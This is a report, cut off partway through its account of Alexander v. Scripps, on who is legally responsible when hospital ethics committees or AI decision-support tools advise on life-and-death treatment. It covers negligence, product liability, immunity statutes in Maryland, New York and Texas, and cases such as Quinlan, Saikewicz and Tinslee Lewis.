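# Who answers for harm when advisory AI shapes life and death decisions

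## Advice, decisions and legal responsibility

Hospital ethics committees are groups of doctors, nurses, social workers, clergy and others who review disputed treatment decisions, especially whether to continue or stop life support. Most only advise, and the treating doctor may reject their recommendations. The committees spread quickly through American hospitals in the 1980s. *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995) reports a survey in which 26% of responding hospitals had one in 1983 and 60% had one two years later. Courts and legislatures have since partly settled who pays when a committee's advice contributes to harm.

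AI advisers now do comparable work. An AI adviser is software that gives a person a score, recommendation or answer to use in a decision. Such software flags drug interactions for doctors, helps insurers review claims and answers questions that patients type in at home. Its makers usually say, as the committees do, that a human makes the decision. Rules written for a committee of hospital staff may not suit a commercial product. It is also unclear whom an injured patient can turn to when the person who made the decision relied on an AI adviser.

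Pope (2011), in *Legal Briefing*, describes a Tennessee dispute that illustrates the difficulty. In late 2009, East Tennessee Children's Hospital told the family of Gabriel Palmer, a nine-month-old with a rare disease of the windpipe, that it considered his care futile and would stop his respirator, medicines and feeding. The ethics committee would meet soon to make the formal decision, but the outcome was already settled. Gabriel's mother sued the hospital and the committee members. The hospital then apparently reversed itself and agreed to keep treating him.

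Suppose the same dispute arose today. After the committee gives its advice, the hospital also runs the boy's record through decision-support software, which gives professionals information or recommendations about a particular case. The software puts his chance of survival at one in a hundred. The doctor stops the respirator and the boy dies. It later turns out that the software had matched his record to a different and deadlier disease. His mother could sue the doctor for malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional. She could sue the hospital, both as the doctor's employer and for its own carelessness in choosing the software. She could also sue the committee's members for bad advice, and the software's maker for carelessness or for selling a defective product. She might lose all of these claims, each for a different reason.

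### The four elements of negligence

Most of these claims would be in tort, the body of law that provides remedies for wrongful injury. In the United States, tort is largely state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The usual claim is negligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists duty, breach, causation and damage as the elements a plaintiff must ordinarily prove. How much it helps a defendant to argue that "it was only advice" varies greatly among the four.

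Final-decision clauses, contract terms that leave the decision to the user, have their greatest effect on whether an adviser owes a duty of care. This duty is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a particular person, and without one there is no negligence, however bad the conduct. Doctors owe it to their patients. An adviser who never met the patient and spoke only to the doctor can argue that it undertook only to inform the doctor. A court that agrees may end the case without considering whether the advice was good. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise*, in which a final-decision clause defeated the claim that a software developer owed a duty.

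Breach means falling short of the care that the duty demands. Doctors must meet the standard of care, which is the skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional in the same situation. Courts have traditionally inferred it from what doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose restatements of the law state courts may adopt or ignore, moved toward a test of reasonable care under which a jury can sometimes find that the custom itself was not good enough. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) cautions that many courts will, for now, continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice. In those courts, a doctor who gave the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability whatever the software recommended, while one who abandoned it on the software's recommendation risks liability. Arguing that the software gave "only advice" does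 little to help the adviser rebut a claim of breach, since people can be careless in giving advice too. The same argument hurts the doctor, because it implies that the decision was the doctor's.

Damage is the simplest of the four. The boy's death is an injury that the law recognises, and nobody's advisory status alters that. (Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.)

Causation has two parts, and an adviser can dispute both. First, the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the doctor had already decided, the advice changed nothing, so the remark that the committee's decision was a foregone conclusion sounds damning but might have helped the committee's members in court. Second, the breach must be a "proximate" cause, meaning that its link to the injury is direct enough. This typically depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated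 the harm. The adviser will say that a professional's free judgment came between the advice and the injury. That argument weakens as reliance becomes more predictable, and a company that sells a program by promising that it outperforms doctors should expect doctors to defer to it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. If the tendency is strong, as some experiments with clinicians suggest, harm from bad output is foreseeable and the human check protects patients less than a final-decision clause implies. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls the idea that AI systems are only ever advisory a "legal fiction" that makes clinicians liable for negligently missing the machine's mistakes. It argues that clinicians are unlikely to catch most of these mistakes, especially when their employer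 has told them that the system performs better than they do. But if even experienced clinicians would have missed the error, patients will struggle to prove that their own clinician was negligent, and the claim may fail.

This leaves what looks like a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist, but clinicians worry about them. A consultant psychiatrist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) expected to be liable for following a recommendation that harmed a patient, but wondered whether the hospital or the software company would be liable if the recommendation was wrong. The psychiatrist said, "There is no answer to that question in Jordanian law."

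### Defective products and the doctor in between

Product liability lets an injured person sue without proving that anyone was careless. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts justify this strict rule partly on the ground that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the consumer can. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design, or its warnings and instructions. For software, the last two matter most. A program developed only on adults' records but sold for use on infants might have a defective design, and a label that didn't mention this limitation might be a defective warning.

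The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that many courts historically refused to treat software as a product. They saw it as a service, or they saw the injury as coming from ideas and expression, where strict liability would raise free-speech problems. Some courts have recently begun to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal district court held that a chatbot was a product so far as the claims arose from defects such as missing age checks, but it dismissed the parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot had expressed. That distinction is awkward for medical advice, because the content of the answer is usually what harms the patient. As of August 2026, the health-related AI suits in the survey were generally at an early stage, and none had produced a finding on the merits.

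The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats software as a product. A third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability, and this presumably includes a doctor's failure to spot the software's error. Nor can a contract exclude or limit that liability toward the injured person. So once the claimant has shown a defect, the maker largely loses two of the best uses of the argument that "a human decides". Showing a defect is still hard, although courts must presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Labelling the software as advisory may also help the maker at this stage, because a court judging whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect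 must consider how the maker presented it and what the instructions said.

Under the learned intermediary rule in American law, a maker of drugs or devices generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, not the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can turn a general warning into advice for that person. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which openly favours the rule, quotes a court's statement that every state has adopted it in some form. The rule applies only to claims about failure to warn, and only if the warning to the doctor was adequate. It does not excuse a defective design.

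Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish two situations that discussions of the rule often conflate. Their example is a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. If software in a hospital's records system makes that mistake, a doctor still stands between the software and the patient, so the rule may protect the developer from a failure-to-warn claim. If a chatbot makes it on the patient's phone, there is no intermediary and therefore no basis for that protection. It is unsettled which theory of liability would apply instead. The patient's own judgment is a poor substitute for the doctor's, since in one experiment the paper cites, lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors'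 answers and trusted both about equally.

The rule's fit is doubtful even when a doctor is present. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) points out that the rule assumes the doctor can judge the risk to a particular patient better than the maker can. When a language model produces a fluent but invented chain of evidence, a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) argues that professional fault, organisational failure and product defect rest on separate legal grounds, so responsibility can be spread across several parties without being lost. This seems right in principle, but in court each party's best defence will often be to blame another, and the patient has to prove a case against at least one of them.

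### Immunity, and three ways of answering for harm

A defendant may not need to dispute any of this if they have immunity, which is legal protection from liability they might otherwise bear, often on condition of good faith. Pope divides the immunities for ethics committees into those that protect the committee and those that protect people who act on its recommendation. Florida's statute protects the committee's members and the facility. Delaware's protects doctors from liability and discipline when they follow the committee's recommendation in certain disputes between relatives. Some states grant both kinds of immunity. In Maryland, when relatives with equal authority disagree, the doctor or a relative must refer the case to the committee, whose members are not liable for advice given in good faith. A doctor who then follows the recommendation is not liable for any claim that valid consent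 was missing.

Whether this leaves nobody answering for the harm depends on what "answering" means. It can mean moral blame, the judgment that someone acted badly and owes an explanation or an apology. It can mean paying the injured person compensation, which under product liability requires no blame. It can also mean discipline, as when a licensing board suspends a doctor or a regulator orders a device off the market, which may protect future patients but doesn't compensate the injured one.

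The statutes treat blame, claims and discipline differently. Florida's immunity, as Pope quotes it, covers only civil actions. New York's also covers criminal liability and findings of unprofessional conduct, for people who act reasonably and in good faith on a committee. Under either statute, a family could still blame a committee that gave thoughtless advice. Payment without blame is also possible. The European Union's directive allows member states to use compensation schemes for victims of defective products when no one can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. An AI adviser has no licence to lose and no money to pay, so blame, claims and discipline can fall only on the people and companies around it.

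### Robertson's scheme

"Advisory" also covers arrangements that differ considerably in practice. In 1984 John Robertson proposed sorting ethics committees by whether the doctor must consult them and whether the doctor must follow their recommendations. Pope calls the classic model "optional-optional", where the first word refers to consulting the committee and the second to following its recommendation. He describes a movement toward the other three combinations. The examples below reflect state law as of 2011.

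| | Following is optional | Following is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Consulting is optional** | Pennsylvania: mental health regulations suggest that a review by an ethics committee "may be helpful" | Texas: a doctor who wants to stop treatment over a family's objection may start a review, and needs the committee's agreement to stop under it |
| **Consulting is mandatory** | Maryland: a provider who thinks an instruction about an incapacitated patient's life support conflicts with accepted standards of care must ask a committee for advice | Florida: for a patient in a persistent vegetative state with no surrogate, doctors may withdraw life support only if a committee approves |

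Pope does not sort the binding examples into the two right-hand cells, and Texas does not fit its cell exactly. The committee's agreement there allows the doctor to stop treatment but does not require it. Only its refusal is binding, because without agreement the doctor loses the statutory route and the immunity that comes with it.

Advisers can also have more influence than their formal position gives them. Heitman writes that a doctor is free to follow all, part or none of a committee's advice. But she also writes that doctors fear a lawsuit if they disagree with it, and that some critics think even informal recommendations work as binding decisions. In Montreal, doctors advised the parents of Phebe Mantha, a newborn on life support, to withdraw it, and the parents agreed. The hospital's ethics committee then met without them and decided to continue treatment. The parents sued for $3.5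 million, arguing that the committee never told them it had no power to decide.

The law can put pressure on doctors and hospitals to consult an adviser and follow its advice, even when neither is formally required. Pope describes two suits, in Maryland and Texas, in which plaintiffs claimed that a hospital was negligent because it had not consulted its ethics committee. Both ended on other grounds, but Pope thinks such claims become more arguable as statutes define committees' roles more clearly. A doctor who goes against a committee's advice is not automatically liable, but doing so can suggest that the doctor acted inappropriately.

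AI advisers could move the same way without legislation. A hospital that buys a program and lets doctors ignore it has an optional-optional adviser. If most competent doctors come to use such programs, the standard of care may require consulting them. Etkin and Joralemon attribute this possibility to other legal scholars. They themselves suggest that doctors may also have to ask patients what a chatbot has told them about their medicines, including drugs they have stopped taking on its advice. Few patients may volunteer this information. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI.

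## In re Quinlan and the committee statutes of Maryland, New York and Texas

In 1976 a New Jersey court held that an ethics committee's agreement could free a doctor from liability for ending life support. The patient was Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 22. On the night of April 15, 1975, for reasons never established, she stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. By the time of the trial she was in intensive care at Saint Clare's Hospital in Denville, in what her doctors called a chronic persistent vegetative state. She slept and woke, blinked and cried out, but had no awareness of her surroundings. Because her brain stem still partly worked, she did not meet the accepted criteria for brain death, and her doctors could not remove the respirator on the ground that she was already dead.

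Her father, Joseph Quinlan, asked for the respirator to be removed after months of indecision and talks with his parish priest and the hospital's chaplain. Her neurologist, Robert Morse, refused. Several experts testified that removal would depart from medical practice. Joseph Quinlan then asked a court to appoint him her guardian, with express power to authorise the removal. He also asked it to bar the doctors, the hospital and the county prosecutor from interfering. The trial judge turned him down and appointed a stranger as guardian of her person.

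On appeal, Chief Justice Hughes (1976) held in *In Re Quinlan*, for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court, that Karen's constitutional right of privacy covered the refusal of life support and that her father could exercise the right for her. Her doctors had testified that fear of liability played no part in their decision. Hughes believed them, but he thought malpractice suits and the threat of prosecution had affected the profession's standards, and he declined to treat those standards as a bar to relief. He hesitated to offer doctors the kind of immunity that judges have, but he thought there must be some way to free them from self-protective worries when they treated dying patients.

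Hughes drew on a law review article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician. Teel had written that doctors were making ethical judgments for which they were sometimes ill equipped, and were taking on civil and criminal liability, often without realising it. She favoured committees of doctors, social workers, lawyers and theologians. Some hospitals already had such committees, whose role was mostly advisory. Teel wrote that a committee "diffuses the responsibility for making these judgments" and might acquire a legal status that allowed decisions then avoided for fear of liability. Hughes called this diffusion the proposal's most appealing feature and compared it to having several judges decide an appeal. Writers on responsibility gaps usually treat the same diffusion as a danger.

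### What the committee had to confirm

The court's order set out four steps:

1. Karen's guardian and family agree to the withdrawal.
2. Her attending doctors conclude that there is no reasonable possibility of her returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and that the life support should stop.
3. The doctors consult the hospital's ethics committee or a similar body.
4. If that body agrees that there is no reasonable possibility of her return to such a state, the doctors may withdraw the life support, and no participant is liable in civil or criminal law, "whether guardian, physician, hospital or others".

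The doctors had to reach two conclusions, and the committee had to check only one of them, the neurological prognosis. It had no formal say on whether stopping treatment was right or on what Karen would have wanted. The court also did not ask it to examine anyone's motives, although Hughes had praised committees for screening out cases tainted by the unworthy motives of a relative or a doctor. A panel of theologians and social workers has little to add to a neurological prognosis. *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts* (Annas and Grodin, 2016) reports that New Jersey renamed the Quinlan-style body a "prognosis committee" and limited its membership to neurologists and neurosurgeons. According to Pope, when the state rewrote its hospital licensing standards in 1990, it let hospitals satisfy them with a multidisciplinary bioethics committee, a prognosis committee or an equivalent.

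The rest of the opinion helps explain why the question was so narrow. Hughes reasoned that the state's interest in preserving life weakens, and the patient's right to refuse treatment grows, as the treatment becomes more invasive and "the prognosis dims". The right therefore depended on the prognosis. Once a second body had confirmed it, the withdrawal was a lawful exercise of Karen's right. Her death would come from existing natural causes and would not be homicide, and the constitutional protection extended to the people whose help she needed. The committee's agreement thus established, for legal purposes, that there was no wrong to excuse. The order went further than this reasoning required, because it did not make the immunity conditional on good faith or reasonable care. On its face, it would have covered a committee that confirmed the prognosis carelessly.

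The experts in the case wrongly believed that Karen could not survive without the respirator. After the ruling her doctors removed it, and she breathed unaided and lived in a nursing home until 1985. The mistake did not affect anyone's immunity, because the committee's question was about her consciousness, not her survival.

Later accounts sometimes describe the ruling as broader than it was. Hoffmann and Tarzian write in *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* that the court recommended an ethics committee for every hospital in the state. Hughes was more tentative, writing of "not necessarily this particular system but some reasonable counterpart". He granted relief for one patient and added in a footnote that the principles might apply to others.

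Courts elsewhere recognised similar rights to refuse treatment, but Annas and Grodin point out that none of them let committees confer immunity. They think an expert committee's agreement still protects doctors by making a successful lawsuit extremely unlikely. Immunity would end a case even if the doctor had been careless, whereas a committee's agreement is evidence of care that a jury can weigh against other evidence. The committee's support also adds to the pressure on doctors to follow its advice. Annas and Grodin, who have both served on such committees, suspect that this pressure deters some doctors from consulting one at all.

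### Saikewicz and the case for judges

Massachusetts took the opposite view the following year. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had leukaemia, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. According to *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?*, he had a mental age of about two years and eight months and could not communicate verbally. A week after the diagnosis, officials at the Belchertown State School asked the probate court to appoint a guardian, and a guardian ad litem (someone a court appoints to represent a person in a particular case) to make the medical decisions. The guardian ad litem accepted that chemotherapy was the medically indicated treatment but recommended against it. The probate judge agreed, and Saikewicz died in September 1976 without receiving it.

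The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the decision and published its full reasons in 1977. It rejected New Jersey's approach of entrusting such choices to the family, the doctors and a committee. Hughes had called routine applications to court a "gratuitous encroachment" on medicine and "impossibly cumbersome". The Massachusetts judges denied that court review encroached on medicine. They said questions of life and death required a process of "detached but passionate investigation and decision", the ideal behind having courts. A judge could consider a committee's advice but would make the final decision.

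Arnold Relman, then editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that this broke with the medical tradition of leaving such decisions to families and doctors, and would needlessly prolong the suffering of many seriously ill people. Others complained that the court had not gone far enough, because it set no rules to ensure that someone would argue each side. Saikewicz's own case partly supports this complaint, because his appointed representative recommended against the standard treatment. In 1980, in *In re Spring*, the court retreated somewhat, explaining that it had not meant to require a judge's advance approval in every case.

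Under *Saikewicz*, responsibility for the decision rests with a judge, who gives reasons and can be corrected by a higher court but cannot be sued for a bad decision. Under *Quinlan*, a private committee conferred similar protection in a meeting with no prescribed hearing and no appeal. The committee process was quicker and cheaper, and probably kinder to a family that agreed with the doctors. Neither ruling dealt with a hospital that wanted to stop treatment over the family's objection.

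That problem arose in Virginia in the case of Baby K. *Foundations in the Law* (Zucker, Allen and colleagues, 2007) reprints much of the trial judge's opinion. Baby K was born in October 1992 without most of her brain and was permanently unconscious. Her mother, who believed that God should decide the moment of death, insisted on a ventilator whenever the girl had trouble breathing. Her doctors asked the ethics committee to help them override the mother. A family practitioner, a psychiatrist and a minister met the doctors, concluded that the care was futile, and recommended going to court if the family would not give way.

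The hospital did so and lost. A federal statute requires hospitals to stabilise patients who arrive in an emergency, and the judge found no exception in it for treatment that doctors consider futile. He also held that refusing the ventilator would violate two laws against disability discrimination. A federal appeals court agreed with him about the emergency-care statute. Three committee members had sided with the doctors, but their support had no legal effect. Such a hospital needed either a court willing to rule in its favour or a statute that gave the committee's agreement some legal effect.

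Most states had no committee statute, and Maryland, New York and Texas are among the few that legislated in any detail. Committees spread mainly because the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals, began in 1992 to require some mechanism for handling ethical problems. Hoffmann and Tarzian cite a finding that over 90% of hospitals had a committee by 1998.

### Maryland protects the adviser

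Maryland was the first state to require committees, in a law that Pope dates to 1986. Each hospital must have a "patient care advisory committee" with at least four members, including a doctor and a nurse who are not directly involved in the patient's care, a social worker, and the chief executive or a delegate. Under the 2005 text of Maryland's section 19-374, the committee "shall give advice" about a patient with a life-threatening condition at a petitioner's request. The committee must make a good-faith effort to tell the patient and close relatives that they may petition it, meet with it, and hear the basis for its advice. The patient's documented wishes take precedence in its deliberations.

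The central immunity shields a committee and its members from liability in court for any advice they give "in good faith". Good faith roughly means honesty of purpose, so a committee that misreads a scan or forgets to ask what the patient wanted is still protected if it was trying to help. The section extends the same protection to people who help hospitals set up a committee and who give advice in good faith.

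This section of the Maryland statute does not protect the doctor who acts on the committee's advice. Another Maryland provision, described in the previous section of this report, protects a doctor who follows a committee's recommendation when relatives disagree, but only against claims that valid consent was missing. In most other disputes, Maryland protects the advisers but leaves the doctor subject to ordinary malpractice law, which is coherent if the doctor really does make the decision.

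The section also deals with rejected advice, which is less common. A hospital is not liable for failing to carry out advice that is "inconsistent with the written policies" of the hospital. If a hospital ignored advice that was consistent with its policies, the patient would still have to prove negligence, but the wording suggests that the legislature thought such a claim possible. The provision also gives hospitals a defence that depends on rules they write themselves. For instance, a Catholic hospital whose policies forbid withdrawing a feeding tube could reject a recommendation to withdraw one without being liable for refusing. The defence does not mention individual doctors.

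The committee's deliberations are confidential, but its advice goes into the patient's medical record. If a doctor departs from that advice, a plaintiff's lawyer may later find evidence of the departure there.

### New York's advice and its three exceptions

New York enacted its Family Health Care Decisions Act in 2010, mainly to settle who decides as the "surrogate" for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Hospitals and nursing homes must have or share an ethics review committee. The current wording, in the New York State Senate's *Ethics review committees* (2025), makes the committee's recommendations and advice "advisory and nonbinding", except in cases covered by two other subdivisions.

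Those subdivisions create three exceptions:

- **A nursing home resident who is neither dying nor permanently unconscious.** The surrogate wants to refuse life-sustaining treatment because the resident has an irreversible or incurable condition and the treatment would be inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome. The refusal takes effect only if the committee or a court finds that it meets the Act's standards. Decisions against resuscitation are exempt.
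- **A hospital patient on artificial food and fluids.** The surrogate wants to stop them on the same ground and the attending practitioner objects. Nobody may stop them until the committee or a court finds that the decision meets the standards.
- **An emancipated minor.** A patient under 18 who legally makes independent medical decisions wants to refuse life-sustaining treatment. The committee must approve.

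In all three, the committee can veto stopping treatment but cannot order a doctor to stop. The choice of cases in which its approval is binding also seems deliberate. When a patient will die within six months with or without treatment, or is permanently unconscious, the question is largely medical and the Act relies on the agreement of two practitioners. The committee's approval becomes binding when someone has to judge whether a life that could continue involves too much suffering, which the Quinlan committee never had to do.

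New York also regulates the committee more closely than Maryland does. A New York committee must have at least five members, one of whom has no governance, employment or contractual tie to the hospital, and nobody connected with the case may sit on it. In disputes and in the three exceptional situations, the committee must notify the people involved, let them present their views and bring an adviser, and give them its response, which goes into the medical record. After the committee has considered withdrawing life support, the hospital must make diligent efforts to inform those people before life support is withdrawn.

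In New York, a separate provision, section 2994-o, gives immunity to committee members, consultants and participants in a committee meeting who act reasonably and in good faith. The reasonableness requirement makes this protection narrower than Maryland's, since a committee could be honest and still unreasonable. The section also protects health care providers who reasonably and in good faith honour a decision made under the Act. Their protection comes from the surrogate's valid decision, and it depends on the committee only where that decision needs the committee's approval.

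An unhappy family might still find it hard to show that a committee behaved unreasonably, because the committee's proceedings and records are confidential and generally inadmissible in court. Patients, surrogates and certain relatives may voluntarily disclose or testify about the proceedings, but committee members may not, so a family can describe only what it heard and received. The state health department can obtain the records where a committee has approved or disapproved a withdrawal under the exceptions, which allows some official scrutiny even when a civil claim has little chance.

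A New York committee cannot release a hospital from a family's demand for treatment. If a surrogate insists on life-sustaining care and the patient would probably die without it, a hospital that disagrees must continue treatment until it transfers the patient or obtains judicial review. New York is close to *Saikewicz* on this point, while Texas allows a committee to release the hospital.

### Texas protects providers who complete the process

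The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 grew out of a task force of health care providers who wanted to resolve end-of-life disputes without going to court. It gives hospitals a procedure for stopping treatment that the family wants. If the hospital's committee agrees with the doctor, the doctor can eventually stop treatment with immunity. A doctor who does not use the procedure must keep treating the patient until there has been a reasonable opportunity for a transfer.

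The legislature amended the process in 2023, through House Bill 3162. In outline, section 166.046 of the state's health code now works as follows:

1. The attending doctor refuses to honour an advance directive, or a treatment decision that someone has made for the patient. The process applies only to patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate.
2. An ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The doctor may not sit on it for that case, and life-sustaining treatment continues during the review.
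3. The hospital gives the patient's representative a written explanation of the process and at least seven days' notice of the meeting. The notice period used to be 48 hours.
4. The representative may attend the meeting and receives the decision in writing. The committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not pass judgment on the patient's quality of life.
5. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital helps look for another provider and continues treatment for 25 days after giving the representative the written decision. Until 2023 it was 10 days.
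6. A court can extend the period, but only if it finds a reasonable expectation that more time will produce a willing provider.
7. If no provider accepts the patient, the hospital and doctor may stop.

A doctor, a health professional under the doctor's direction or a hospital that has followed these steps is immune from civil and criminal liability and from licensing discipline. Thomas Mayo, a law professor who co-chaired two hospital ethics committees, explained in Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* that providers must "scrupulously observe" the procedure to get the protection. A court deciding whether the immunity applies would therefore mainly check notices, dates and the committee's decision, and might never consider whether the prognosis was sound.

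In Texas, a doctor whose committee agrees with them can gain an immunity broader in some respects than the one in *Quinlan*, since it also blocks professional discipline and applies even when the family objects. This is hard to reconcile with Annas and Grodin's statement that no state outside New Jersey gave committees the power to grant immunity, although the statement is true of state courts.

Two early cases show how the process worked under the old deadlines. Doctors put Sun Hudson, a baby with a lethal form of dwarfism, on a ventilator while they worked out his diagnosis, and then recommended withdrawing it. His mother refused. The committee met with her, the hospital failed to find anyone to take him, and a restraining order gave her 14 more days before the hospital ended treatment and he died. Tirhas Habtegiris, a 27-year-old with cancer, died in 2005 within minutes of being taken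 off her ventilator, after the 10 days had run out. The hospital maintained that she was unconscious, but her family described her as awake and alert. A trial would normally resolve a dispute like that, but under the Act a completed process can make the trial unnecessary.

Good figures on how often Texas committees side with doctors are hard to find. Mayo counted 592 formal consultations under the Act between 2001 and 2005, of which 490 concerned the end of life. A quarter were explicit disputes about futile treatment, and in 12 of those the family received the 10-day notice. He described the rest as resolved without dispute. Roughly one futility dispute in ten therefore went to the final stage, which supports the claim that the process mostly leads to agreement. But these numbers do not show how often committees agreed with doctors, because a case could end before a notice if the committee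 backed the family, if the patient died or moved, or if the family gave in once the committee had backed the doctor. The count also does not distinguish families who gave in because they expected to lose from families persuaded by a good conversation. The 2023 amendments require hospitals to report to the state on how these reviews end, which should eventually make the outcomes easier to distinguish.

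### Tinslee Lewis and due process

Tinslee Lewis was born in February 2019 with a rare heart defect and depended on a ventilator at Cook Children's Medical Center, a private non-profit hospital in Fort Worth. In October 2019 the hospital's committee agreed with her doctors that treatment should stop. Her mother sued under state law and under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while exercising state power. She argued that the Texas process would take her daughter's life without due process of law.

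Cook Children's Medical Center replied in its *Brief in Response to Plaintiff's Request for Injunctive Relief* (2019) that the Act was constitutional and that the constitutional guarantee did not bind its staff because they were not state actors. It added that the Act permits extra time only when there is a prospect of finding a willing provider, and does not allow an indefinite injunction. A trial judge refused the mother's request for a temporary injunction on January 2, 2020.

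The Texas Second Court of Appeals (2020) reversed that decision on July 24 by two votes to one, holding that the mother had shown a probable right to relief. The majority accepted that most treatment decisions in private hospitals are private acts, but saw this one differently. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *T.L. v. Cook Children's Med. Ctr*, the judges reasoned that a doctor who overrides a parent, and in effect consents on the child's behalf, exercises a power that traditionally belongs only to the state. This power, *parens patriae*, allows the state to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The state must follow strict procedural safeguards when it uses the power against a parent, and the majority believed Texas could not avoid them by handing the decision to a hospital.

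Gabriel (2020), in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, dissented on the ground that the hospital's treatment decision was not state action. A health law blog post, *2nd Court of Appeals (Fort Worth) Rules in Tinslee Lewis Case* (2020), supported her position. The concern behind the dissent is serious. Legislatures routinely grant immunities to private parties, and if that made the recipients state actors, much ordinary medical practice would become subject to constitutional litigation. The majority's answer depends on the particular power involved and on the patient being a child whose parent had refused consent, so it is less clear how the reasoning would apply to an adult.

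In the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for the State of Texas*, the governor and the attorney general supported the mother and argued that the Act denied patients due process. The Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal in October 2020. The hospital then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cook Children's Medical Center, Petitioner v. T. L., a Minor, et al* (2020), and the justices turned it down in January 2021. Tinslee went home in April 2022, about two and a half years after the committee had agreed to end her treatment.

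The ruling did not strike down the Act. An intermediate court issued it at a preliminary stage, and it concerned the older version of the Act, which had shorter deadlines. The federal claim matters for liability because a state legislature can excuse people from the state's own tort law but not from liability under the federal Constitution. If a hospital that uses the Texas process against a parent is a state actor, completing every step might protect it from a malpractice suit but still leave it open to a constitutional claim that the steps themselves were unfair.

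Critics say the process is unfair because the committee belongs to the hospital whose doctor it is reviewing, and the hospital largely chooses its members. They also object that the Act allows a request for more time but no appeal on whether the committee was right. Robert Fine, a doctor who helped draft the Act, told Relias Media that the task force had considered requirements for members and their skills but could not agree on any. Hoffmann and Tarzian describe similar criticism of committees in general, including that health professionals dominate them and that some exist to protect the institution. In a survey they cite, covering Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, most respondents in two of the three jurisdictions reported that the legal consequences of a recommendation influenced their committee a great deal. The survey is not evidence about Texas, but it raises a concern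 about a system in which the hospital's immunity depends on the committee's agreement.

Defenders reply that the critics compare the process with an ideal court hearing instead of with what families had before. Fine and Mayo describe the Act as a way to make doctors and relatives talk when death cannot be postponed indefinitely. They point out that informal consultations usually come before the formal meeting. At Baylor, where Fine worked, the committee had 35 to 40 regularly trained members from inside and outside the hospital. Cook Children's also maintained that Tinslee was in pain, and a doctor who believes a treatment only hurts a child has a moral objection to being forced to continue it.

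The 2023 amendments address some of this criticism. Seven days give a family time to find a lawyer or a second opinion, and 25 days make a transfer more realistic. The ban on judging quality of life responds to the fear that committees will give up on disabled patients. But a committee may still consider whether treatment merely prolongs dying or causes severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh, and the line between those judgments and judgments about quality of life will not always be clear. The committee still belongs to the hospital, and a court still cannot use the extension procedure to review its reasoning.

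Robertson's scheme sorts committees by whether consulting them is optional and whether following their advice is optional. These regimes also differ in whom they protect, so the table includes that too.

| Regime | Consulting the committee | Following its view | Adviser | Person who follows the advice | Person who rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quinlan* order, 1976 | Mandatory before withdrawal under the order | Mandatory in one direction: no withdrawal under the order without agreement | Apparently protected, as a "participant" | Protected from civil and criminal liability | Not protected if life support stops without the committee's agreement |
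| *Saikewicz*, 1977 | Optional; a judge may seek a committee's advice | Optional; the judge decides | No special protection | Protection comes from the court's order, not the advice | The judge is free to reject it |
| Maryland | Usually optional; mandatory in some disputes | Optional | Protected if acting in good faith | Doctor protected against missing-consent claims in some family disputes | Hospital protected if the advice conflicts with its written policies |
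| New York | Usually optional; mandatory in the exceptions unless a court reviews the decision where the Act allows it | Optional; in the exceptions, treatment cannot stop without approval | Protected if acting reasonably and in good faith | Provider protected when honouring a valid decision reasonably and in good faith | No specific protection for rejecting advice |
| Texas | Optional, but necessary for the statutory immunity | Mandatory in one direction: no immunity for stopping without agreement | Committee members not named in this immunity | Doctor and hospital protected from civil, criminal and disciplinary action if they complete the process | Not protected if treatment stops against the committee's view |

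## Alexander v. Scripps and the duty of committee members

A California statute can protect doctors who refuse treatment a family wants, but a court there has protected committee members more directly. In *Alexander v. Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla* (2018), the California Court of Appeal held that four doctors who had advised on a dying woman's treatment owed her no duty of care. A ruling like this protects advisers even if they were careless, and unlike the immunities in Maryland and New York, it does not depend on good faith.

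Elizabeth Alexander was 70 and had stage four pancreatic cancer, which had spread to her liver and bones. In her advance directive, a document recording her wishes in case she became unable to express them, she asked for all measures to prolong her life and named her son Christopher to decide for her. He completed a form requesting "full code" treatment, which meant staff would attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped.

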